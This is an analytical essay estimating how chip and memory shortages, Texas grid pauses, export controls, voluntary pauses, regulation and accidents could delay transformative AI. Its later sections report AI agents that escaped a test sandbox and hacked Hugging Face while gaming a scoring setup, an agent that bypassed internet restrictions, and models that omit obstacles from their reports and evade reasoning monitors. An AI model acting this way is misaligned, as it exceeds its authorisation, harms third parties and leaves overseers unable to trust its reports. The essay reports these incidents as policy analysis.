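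Supply might have grown faster still with enough memory, but nobody has measured by how much. If the shortage turned fivefold growth into fourfold, each year of shortage would delay transformative AI by about a month, and the shortage could last several years. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports that the head of Taiwan's Team Group expects the worst to continue until mid-2027 and doubts that supply will match demand before late 2028. *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that the manufacturer SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, when one of its new plants should open. Both companies sell memory and benefit when worried customers order early. Their warnings are also public, so a forecast made now should already include a long shortage, and only a shortage worse than expected would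 move transformative AI further away.

### Power and the Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, ordered an audit of data centres waiting to connect to the state's power grid, and paused new connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that data centres accounted for about 90% of the requests.

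Very little of that was about to become computing power. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, put only 204 projects, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier in September. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that the pause also exempted data centres outside ERCOT's territory and those with their own power supply. Some developers could avoid the grid by installing gas turbines. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so a pause of a few months might not delay a project that had barely begun construction in August.

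Chips meant for Texas can also go elsewhere. The chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, told investors that the shortage was of chips, not power, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. TSMC has an interest in the question, but if he is right, chips that a Texas data center has no electricity to run would mostly go to another data center. Even if the pause left 5% of the frontier's computing power idle, the delay would be about a week, and developers would recover most of that time once the data centers had power.

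If restrictions on data centres lasted long enough or spread to enough places, power could replace chips as the scarcest input, and each further restriction would then cause a longer delay. Texas resumed environmental permits for data centres in November, but its pause on grid connections still appeared to be in force at the end of the month. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised a moratorium, as KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports. New York had started its own year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*.

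### A fall in investment

Training compute grows mostly because developers spend more on it. If spending stayed flat for a year, developers could still buy chips with 49% more performance per dollar, but they would lose the 3.5-fold growth in spending. That loss equals 0.54 orders of magnitude of compute, or about five and a half months of progress. If spending fell by half instead, the loss would be about eight and a half months.

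Investors have some reason to worry. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, these companies need to draw on savings, borrow or sell new shares to keep expanding.

A crash in chip purchases would delay transformative AI less than an equal fall in training budgets, because the old chips would still work. Developers that survived could buy data centres from those that failed. Memory might also become cheap. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the risk that the present shortage will lead to overcapacity. If investors returned, the available data centres and cheap memory could help developers make up some of the delay. But if investors had left because AI had stopped improving, forecasters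 should move the date later than the lost spending alone would justify.

### A war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan could stop production at most of the plants that make the best AI chips. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China would probably gain little by capturing the plants, because it would struggle to win the cooperation of TSMC's employees or train replacements. The war would therefore mainly reduce the supply of these chips for everyone.

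Developers would still have their existing chips, and these would be fairly new. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the last year. Developers could also protect their largest training runs for a while. If training uses only a tenth of research compute, as Whitfill and colleagues assume, a developer could double its training compute by cutting experiments by about a ninth, though this would somewhat slow the improvement of its algorithms.

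Two years without any growth in compute would delay progress by about 14 months in the simple calculation, and by up to two years if algorithmic progress depended fully on chips. A war would probably cause a longer delay because production would not resume at its old volume. If the world's factories restarted at a fifth of pre-war output and then grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need another 21 months to return to the pre-war level. Samsung and Intel could fill part of the gap, but a total delay of several years still seems plausible. That would be a much larger setback than the memory shortage or the Texas pause.

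China's own chip plants would suffer less, but they are not very competitive, and China might lose the foreign chips it still relies on. The United States could therefore keep its lead in computing power even as both countries slowed down. The chance of such a conflict may also depend on AI. Lawfare suggests that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was close to a breakthrough, they might look for ways to slow it, as Washington has tried to slow China.

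### Export controls on China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though not consistently. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip. In November the bureau tightened the rules on renting chips. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs licensed chips if it gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

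Chinese developers are short of computing power. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites estimates that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's data centres, which uses the company's own chips, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers while it added capacity.

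A gap of 70% to 15% would put China about seven months behind at the rates in the worked example. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, trailed the best closed models by six to seven months on cybersecurity. The match may be a coincidence, because the comparison covers only one model and one kind of skill, and a country's chip total is weak evidence of how many chips went into a particular training run.

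Export controls also don't explain the whole gap. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Chan listed limited capital alongside limited compute as a constraint on Chinese companies. Chinese companies have also found ways around the controls. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. If the November rule removed all of that rented compute, it would set Chinese developers back by five or six weeks. A former OpenAI researcher has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models with banned Nvidia chips. If so, the quality of Chinese models suggests that the actual controls have achieved less than their supporters hoped, but it doesn't prove that strict controls would fail.

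Critics of the controls argue that they push China to become more efficient and to make its own chips. Chan writes that China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models, partly because it lacks compute, and that the government wants nearly everything in the chip supply chain produced at home. Chinese companies have put more effort into their own AI chips since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, and US officials approved H200 sales partly to weaken the incentive to do so. But Chinese regulators then considered requiring companies to buy domestic chips before they could import Nvidia's. The Chinese government appears to want independence whether or not the US allows sales, so it is hard to tell how much of the effort the controls caused.

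A chip shortage gives researchers a stronger reason to save compute, but it also leaves them less compute for the experiments that show how. US developers also have good reason to be efficient, since a better algorithm lets them get more from their chips. Chinese developers may well have found methods they would otherwise have missed, but this doesn't show that their algorithms improved faster overall than they would have with more chips.

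Even controls that slow China might not delay transformative AI. While chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy will usually go to someone else. The January rule therefore required exporters to certify that sales to China would not divert manufacturing capacity from US customers. Suppose the controls raise the US share of the world's AI compute from 60% to 70% and cut China's from 25% to 15%. At the earlier rates, they would set Chinese developers back by a little over two months and bring US developers forward by about three weeks. If a US company was going to build transformative AI first, the technology would arrive slightly sooner. The controls would delay it if a Chinese company was going to build it first, or if US companies used a larger lead to slow down.

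## Pauses and regulation

Developers can also slow down by choice or because a government requires it. This usually delays transformative AI by less time than they announce, because a developer that hasn't slowed down may build it first.

Suppose the leading developer is two months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six months. The rival catches up after two months and leads for the remaining four, so the pause delays transformative AI by at most two months. If both stop, the delay is at most the leader's lead over the third developer. The delay reaches the full six months only if every serious contender stops, and even then developers may make up some of the time afterwards.

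Amodei applied this rule to countries in a September 2026 essay urging developers to "pace the frontier". He wrote that Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed down by more than their lead over authoritarian states (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

The rule assumes the leads are known, but real races are less predictable, so even a developer without a lead can delay the finish a little by stopping. Suppose two developers are level, and each has an equal chance of finishing in 30, 36 or 42 months, independently of the other. The first to finish takes 33.3 months on average. If one of them stops for six months, the average rises to 35.3. This two-month delay comes from the cases in which the developer that stopped would have finished first.

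### How far apart the developers are

The leading US companies are very close in capability, at least in the models they have released. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Mowshowitz reported that the two were level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Astra was three points behind on a similar index from Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point behind Astra. If any one of the three companies stopped, progress in the best released models would probably be delayed by only weeks.

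Their unreleased models may be further apart. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so.

Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI finds that their models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. But it dates models by public release, and US companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the gap, which is its author's personal estimate.

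Open models, which anyone can download and run, also trail by a wide margin. In mid-November, Mowshowitz noted that nobody had released an open model in the same class as Fable. Anthropic had launched the first Fable model by June, so the gap was at least five months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this is partly the same gap.

These gaps would shrink if the leaders stopped, because the followers learn from them. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top US companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead (the growth rates in the earlier worked example give about 12). It estimates that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead through distillation, which is training a model on a better model's outputs. ChinaTalk suspects that other kinds of copying also help. For example, a developer that waits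 a few months can often buy the same training data much more cheaply.

If every US company stopped, Chinese developers could still learn from existing US models, but they would soon have nothing new to copy. They would need about seven months to reach the present US level if they kept their usual pace, and 13 or 14 if they had to do it alone. The actual time would probably be in between, and could be closer to the higher figure if US companies get better at preventing distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them.

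| Who stops for a year | Who continues | Most that the world is likely to gain |
|---|---|---|
| One leading US company | Other US companies at about the same level | A few weeks to a few months |
| All US companies | Chinese companies | 7 to 12 months |
| All US and Chinese companies | Nobody close behind | 12 months, less any recovery |

### What builds up during a halt

How much lost progress developers recover after a pause depends on what accumulates during it. This problem, called overhang, has been part of the debate since March 2023, when more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the best-known call for a pause, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Critics argued that developers would return from a pause to a stock of unused chips and quickly make up the lost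 progress.

For example, suppose every developer stops training and research for six months, but chip plants keep running and developers keep buying chips. At the growth rates given earlier, effective compute would have grown by 0.59 orders of magnitude without the halt, with 0.35 coming from more computing power and 0.24 from better algorithms. When the halt ends, developers have all the chips they would have had anyway, so they recover the 0.35 once they have trained models on them. They are still missing the 0.24, which takes about two and a half months to make up, so the halt delays transformative AI by about that long.

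If researchers keep working on algorithms at half speed during the halt, the delay falls to just over one month. If developers stop buying chips and chip plants cut production, the delay is closer to six months. A halt that covers only large training runs therefore causes a much shorter delay than one that also covers research and chip purchases.

During a halt, chips, data and published ideas can still accumulate, but nobody runs large experiments, and researchers don't get the help that better AI would have given them. Losing that help matters more now than in 2023, if METR is right that AI causes most of the speed-up at Anthropic.

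Catch-up would make a pause useless only if developers recovered all the lost progress. Some critics conclude that a pause is useless, but full recovery seems unlikely because several of the inputs don't accumulate. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped and then quickly returned to its old trend, and found no clear example. This is evidence against a general tendency to catch up, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because few technologies have paused while their most important input kept growing several-fold a year.

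Others argue that catch-up makes a pause dangerous. A commenter on the forum post *AI pause will likely backfire* suggested that a temporary slowdown might delay powerful AI but shorten "crunch time", the final period before it arrives. If developers in the example recover the missing 0.35 orders of magnitude within three months of restarting, they progress at more than twice the normal speed, and people have less time to test each new level of ability before the next one. A pause could therefore increase risk even though it delays powerful AI.

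AI companies can expand because investors expect rapid progress. In the forum post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks a pause would probably destroy that momentum and cause an AI winter, a long period of low investment. Compute would then grow only as chips got better, and at the earlier rates a developer that needed four more orders of magnitude of effective compute would take about six years instead of three and a half. In that case, the loss of investment would matter far more than the pause itself.

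The two worries can't both be fully right, because overhang requires companies to keep buying chips during the halt, and in a winter they stop. Overhang seems more likely after a halt of a few months, because companies have already ordered their chips and investors expect the halt to end soon. A halt of several years is more likely to drive investors away.

wolajacy also fears that humanity would never restart. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers that risk low, since people are unlikely to forget about a technology that could be so valuable. Her argument is persuasive about "never", but it doesn't show how soon the money would return.

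### OpenAI's halts in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. On 18 August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week later.

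OpenAI announced a second, broader halt in late September, after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done.

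GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the training pause as brief and said OpenAI had "only recently" resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. The second halt therefore lasted less than eight weeks. Customers waited two to seven weeks longer than they would have for GPT-6.1, depending on when in October that model was due, and they got a newer model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer model gives better results on demanding tasks while producing less text.

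The halt may have delayed OpenAI even though GPT-6.2 followed so quickly. If training had only recently resumed, OpenAI had probably done most of the work on GPT-6.2 before the halt, and any delay would appear mainly in the model after it. Together the two halts stopped parts of OpenAI's training for less than ten weeks. Its existing models remained on sale throughout, and the restrictions applied only to its most capable models.

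The delay for the world was smaller still, because OpenAI's rivals kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week that OpenAI announced its second halt, and METR saw no slowdown at Anthropic up to October. If Anthropic was already ahead internally, the halts may not have delayed transformative AI at all. If the two companies were level, a delay of a week or two seems plausible. Shelving GPT-6.1 probably added almost nothing to that, because OpenAI could still learn from the model and apply the lessons to the next one.

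The extra weeks also had mixed results for safety. OpenAI added stronger monitoring and safeguards, but the delay did not produce a clearly better-behaved model. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

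Competition makes longer halts by one company unlikely. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) points out that each week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework, as revised in 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

### Rules that stop, delay or inspect

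A law could make all US developers slow down together, so none would fall behind the others. How much it delayed transformative AI would depend on which part of AI development it restricted.

The most drastic proposals would stop training. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of about ten years, enforced through the design of chips. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday. Instead of chips that can train frontier models, manufacturers would make "inference-only" chips, which would run existing models efficiently but lack operations that training needs. People could keep using AI, and the chips that accumulated during the pause would be nearly useless for training, which would remove much of the overhang.

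If every country with advanced chip plants took part, this could delay transformative AI by most of a decade. Algorithms would still improve, and governments would have to control the training chips that already exist, including those in the Texas data centre where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra. If only US companies obeyed, the delay would likely be around a year at most, even though the proposal lasts ten years, because it would depend on how long Chinese developers took to pass the present US frontier.

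Other rules delay release. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to block Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira welcomed this as proof that a government could halt an AI model, though he thought the government had acted clumsily and for bad reasons. The block did not stop Anthropic from developing the next versions, and by November the company was selling Fable 5.2.

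A release delay has little direct effect on the distance to transformative AI, because the developer can keep using the model internally, including for AI research. The developer loses some revenue, which might eventually mean it buys fewer chips. Chinese developers, however, can't copthe newest models until they are released. ChinaTalk estimates that if US companies held models back for an extra six months, the lost copying would slow Chinese developers enough to roughly offset the public lead the US companies gave up. A release delay could therefore slow the followers more than the leaders, and transformative AI would first arrive at about the same time as it would have without the delay.

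Rules that require tests and reports have the least predictable effect. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) summarises the principles for a federal law that Amodei proposed on 30 November. Companies would assess the risks before each frontier training run and before using a new model internally. They would report serious incidents, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators access much like an employee's. If companies did most of this alongside their normal work, it might delay each model by days or weeks. A regulator with the power to block models could delay one for much longer, but only if the tests found it dangerous.

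Amodei also proposed a waiting period before developers could use a new model to improve the next one. This would restrict research directly, so it could have a larger effect than the reports. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum, so a final law could be stricter. Grace expects that when regulators get the details wrong, they will usually slow AI unintentionally. That outcome would still suit someone who only wants transformative AI to come later.

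Eli Lifland would rather limit how much compute companies can use for AI research. Progress depends on multiplying compute, so losing half of theirs would set US companies back by only about three months at the earlier rates, though the delay would grow if running fewer experiments also slowed their progress on algorithms. They would still have eight times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that the United States could slow down somewhat on its own without losing its lead.

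### The dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander started a long argument about whether careful developers should stop even if their rivals won't. His post *Against SURA* named the position he opposed "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". His definition, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is that companies that take the danger seriously should stop, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not they expect anyone else to follow.

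Alexander defended a mutual pause in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. Under it, the US and China would stop training new models, but people would keep using existing ones. He calls working for a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is better but will probably fail, which leaves much of the hope for survival in Plan C.

Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarizes Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA*. The companies that care most about safety race to build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree with each other to pause and work on making one system safe, which they release just before other companies catch up. Their lead determines how many months they have for this work. By Alexander's reasoning, a company that stops now uses up its lead before the period when it would matter most.

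Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that this amounts in practice to accelerating because "we are the good guys", an argument other developers can also make about themselves. He says he has only medium confidence in his view. Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause will probably fail and that much of the hope lies in Plan C, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that a moderate push for unilateral stopping would harm Plan C, and thinks it might help.

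Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander argued against too weak a version of a unilateral pause. Irving defends a version in which a company stops its frontier training on its own terms, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if others don't join. The company risks some of its lead but stays in the race.

Several of their disagreements are about facts, and the most important for the distance to transformative AI is whether anyone else would join a pause. If a three-month pause by one company had a 10% chance of setting off a year-long halt by everyone, that chance would add more than a month of delay on average, before subtracting any time made up later. At 1%, it would add less than four days. Alexander's alternative is to ask companies to promise to stop if everyone else does. Irving replies that such promises may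 be harder to obtain than an actual pause, because a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions.

Companies have so far been more willing to endorse a joint pause or slowdown than to stop training. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would probably support a pause if every company and country joined, according to Shapira's *Special Report*. In March, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 424* (2026) that Anthropic had shown interest in a mutual pause but had not committed to one. In June, the company warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower progress in September, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed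 the idea within nine hours. But when OpenAI halted training later that month, no rival did the same. This suggests that companies are unlikely to copy a rival's pause, although OpenAI stopped to fix its own safeguards and did not ask anyone to join it.

They also disagree about whether racing produces a lasting lead. Mowshowitz argues that advancing AI leaves everyone less time. The evidence on copying partly supports him, since it seems to let Chinese developers close about half the lead that US companies should get from their extra compute. The other half remains, so a careful company that races still gains some lead over its followers, though it also speeds them up.

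Buterin doubts that the leading companies would stop at the critical point, and Alexander conceded in a later reply that they might not. In the same reply, quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander compares unilateral stopping to asking Ukraine to surrender. Pace prefers the example of a Mexican militia that plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, and promises to restore democracy afterwards. Which comparison fits depends largely on how much safer a careful company's superintelligence would be than a careless one's. OpenAI's halts show that a leading company will sometimes stop for weeks at its own expense, but they are little evidence of what it would do if it were close to building superintelligence and a rival were close behind.

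Resignations are another point of dispute. Alexander thinks they remove the people a careful company most needs, while Mowshowitz thinks they plainly succeed in raising the alarm. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit in September with a public warning, and within days members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI. That fits Mowshowitz's view, but the Hugging Face attack and the approaching elections were also pushing Congress to act, and Congress did not stop anyone from training a model.

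Finally, they disagree about how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. If it takes only a few months of concentrated work, Plan C's lead could be decisive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refuses and seems determined to race, he recommends that US companies resume as slowly as they can without falling behind.

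## Safety failures, accidents and disasters

Support for slowing AI tends to grow after something goes wrong. But people use "a setback for AI safety" both when safety has got worse and when they have only learned that it was already bad. A loss of safety raises the risk of catastrophe, but bad news about an existing fault can lower it, because nobody can fix a fault they don't know about.

Anthropic made safety worse in February 2026, when it removed a pledge from its safety policy. In 2023 the company had promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reprints a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders later quoted this promise and demanded that the leading developers pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over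 its competitors. How much the change raised the risk depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its promise under pressure. If it wouldn't have, the old pledge offered little protection, and the main effect of removing it was that outsiders learned this.

OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor involves both kinds of setback. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they act, and developers scan the text for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI made safety worse by training a model whose reasoning reveals less, but reporting the problem helped a little because people who rely on this monitoring now know to trust it less.

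Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Researchers find a serious fault, and she raises her estimate to 14%. Developers then fix part of the fault, and she lowers it to 12%. Her estimate is higher than when she began, but the discovery still made the world safer, because the right comparison is with a world where nobody noticed the fault and the risk stayed at 14%.

Counts of accidents can mislead in the same way. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly reported only 27 cases, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. If the figure is right, a law requiring full disclosure would have tripled the public count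 without any change in how the agents behaved.

### How an accident changes the pace of AI

An accident can slow AI directly by destroying equipment or putting a model out of use. This effect is usually small, because developers keep copies of their models.

Lost trust after an accident can slow AI development more than the direct damage does. Customers may cancel contracts, investors may withdraw, and towns may refuse new data centres. Governments may also impose new rules, from reporting duties to a halt in training.

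Safety spending can both slow and speed up progress toward transformative AI. At first it takes researchers and chips away from making models more capable, but some safety work also makes products better. A company will pay more for an agent that follows instructions and stops when a task is impossible, and the developer can spend the extra revenue on its next model.

An accident can even speed up AI development, because it shows what the technology can do. A government that sees AI agents break into a well-defended company may decide it needs such agents before its rivals get them. Sanders's letter quoted the head of the CIA as calling AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". Sanders meant this as a reason to stop, but governments that feared nuclear weapons often tried to build their own.

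### What makes an accident change policy

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an accident that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland developed the theory in *After Disaster* (1997), which compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests greater harm could follow, and the harm falls mainly on one place or group. The public also learns of it at about the same time as policymakers, so officials and companies have little chance to settle on a reassuring account first.

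A disaster draws attention, but attention alone doesn't produce a law. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. Legislators already had drafts to work from, and environmental groups were ready to campaign for them. Nobody doubted where the oil had come from, and television showed the dying birds. Hurricanes have often done far more damage, but Birkland found that few organised groups used them to press for preventive measures, so Congress mostly sent relief money.

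An accident is therefore most likely to change policy when its cause is clear, somebody has already worked out a solution, and an organised group keeps pushing for it after the news coverage fades. It also helps if the industry can't easily block the change. These conditions make some action more likely, but that action may not address the danger.

### Nuclear power

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States collapsed several years before a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, according to the US Energy Information Administration. People still often blame the accident for ending the growth of nuclear power in the country.

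| Period | Reactors ordered by US utilities |
|---|---|
| 1972–1974 | About 110 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 |
| 1979–2007 | None |

Reactor orders fell from about 36 a year to about three before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident can't have caused that fall. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing much more than utilities had expected. The accident may have prevented a recovery, since regulators stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and then demanded expensive changes, but slow growth in demand might have prevented one anyway.

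American nuclear capacity roughly doubled between 1979 and 1990, even though new orders had all but stopped, because utilities finished many of the reactors they had already started. Either orders or capacity alone would have given a misleading picture of the industry. AI has a similar lag. An accident that frightened investors in 2027 would have little effect on data centres due to open that year.

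The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was much worse. It killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months and spread radioactive material across Europe. It couldn't reduce American reactor orders, which were already at zero, and construction starts worldwide had already fallen by more than half between their 1976 peak and the early 1980s. Its effects were clearest in particular countries, such as Italy, which voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its last reactors by 1990. France, which already got about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, kept building. If AI follows the same pattern, the countries that depend on it most will be the least willing to give it up after an accident, and they are likely to include those leading its development.

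### Virus research after COVID-19

In 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments that could make influenza and coronaviruses more dangerous. Scientists had argued about such work for several years. That summer, accidents at government laboratories exposed workers to anthrax and revealed other safety failures. Nobody fell ill, but the pause came within months. The government lifted it in 2017.

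COVID-19 then killed millions of people. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The US government wrote stricter rules for dangerous research, but it did not order another funding pause until May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began. Meanwhile, governments planned more laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. Filippa Lentzos and Gregory Koblentz, who track these laboratories, counted 59 in operation, under construction or planned in 2021, and 69 in 2023.

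So harmless accidents with a clear cause led to a pause much faster than a disaster whose cause was disputed. This counts against the common assumption that a big enough catastrophe will make governments act. The cause of an AI disaster could easily be disputed too. If an AI agent helped cause a financial crash, for example, its developer would have a strong incentive to blame the traders who used it.

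COVID-19 is weaker evidence about disasters that everyone agrees AI caused. Much of the new research was meant to prepare for the next pandemic, so the case doesn't show that governments learned nothing. But more laboratories mean more places where an accident can happen.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch harmed nobody, but it alarmed Americans because a rival had got to orbit first and could build rockets able to reach the United States. Within a year, Congress created the space agency NASA and funded science education, and the Defense Department set up the research agency now called DARPA.

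The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955 and launched a satellite less than four months after Sputnik, so the alarm did little to bring that launch forward. It did much more to increase later spending on space. NASA's yearly budget grew from under $100 million in 1958 to over $5 billion by 1965, though part of that increase was a response to the Soviet Union putting the first person into space in 1961.

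People tend to restrict a technology when they are afraid of the technology itself, and to build more of it when they are afraid that someone else has it. People near Three Mile Island were afraid of the reactor, while Americans after Sputnik in 1957 were afraid of the Soviet Union. An AI accident could cause either fear. When an American company's agents attack another American company, Congress has a reason to regulate. If the same agents had belonged to a Chinese company, many members would probably have demanded faster American development.

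### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than it applies to the models it sells. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. While looking for ways to pass the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, although no human had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the agents already had the answers they needed and carried on because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score them.

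Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). The agents got some private data and many passwords, but the damage was limited. Hugging Face said they had accessed only five customer datasets. The larger concern was that hundreds of agents had worked together on an attack that nobody wanted.

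OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", meaning an alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could make people act on larger risks. One of its teams had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't understand how serious this was. OpenAI also had software that could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running the software on these tests. In this case, the attack made people notice that safety was already bad.

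### What the attack changed

The attack had its clearest effects at OpenAI. The company restricted access to the research model most responsible and began requiring that its more capable models' reasoning be monitored whenever they use tools in training or testing. It also started training agents to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI says this work caused significant costs and delays to frontier research, including the training pauses discussed earlier. But it attributes the new safeguards to Astra's cyber abilities as well as the attack, so some of them would probably have come anyway.

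Other developers had also become more careful before July. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, traces the caution to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose security skills had alarmed people months earlier. On 14 July, a week before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body to test frontier models. The attack can't have given him the idea, though it may have helped him find support.

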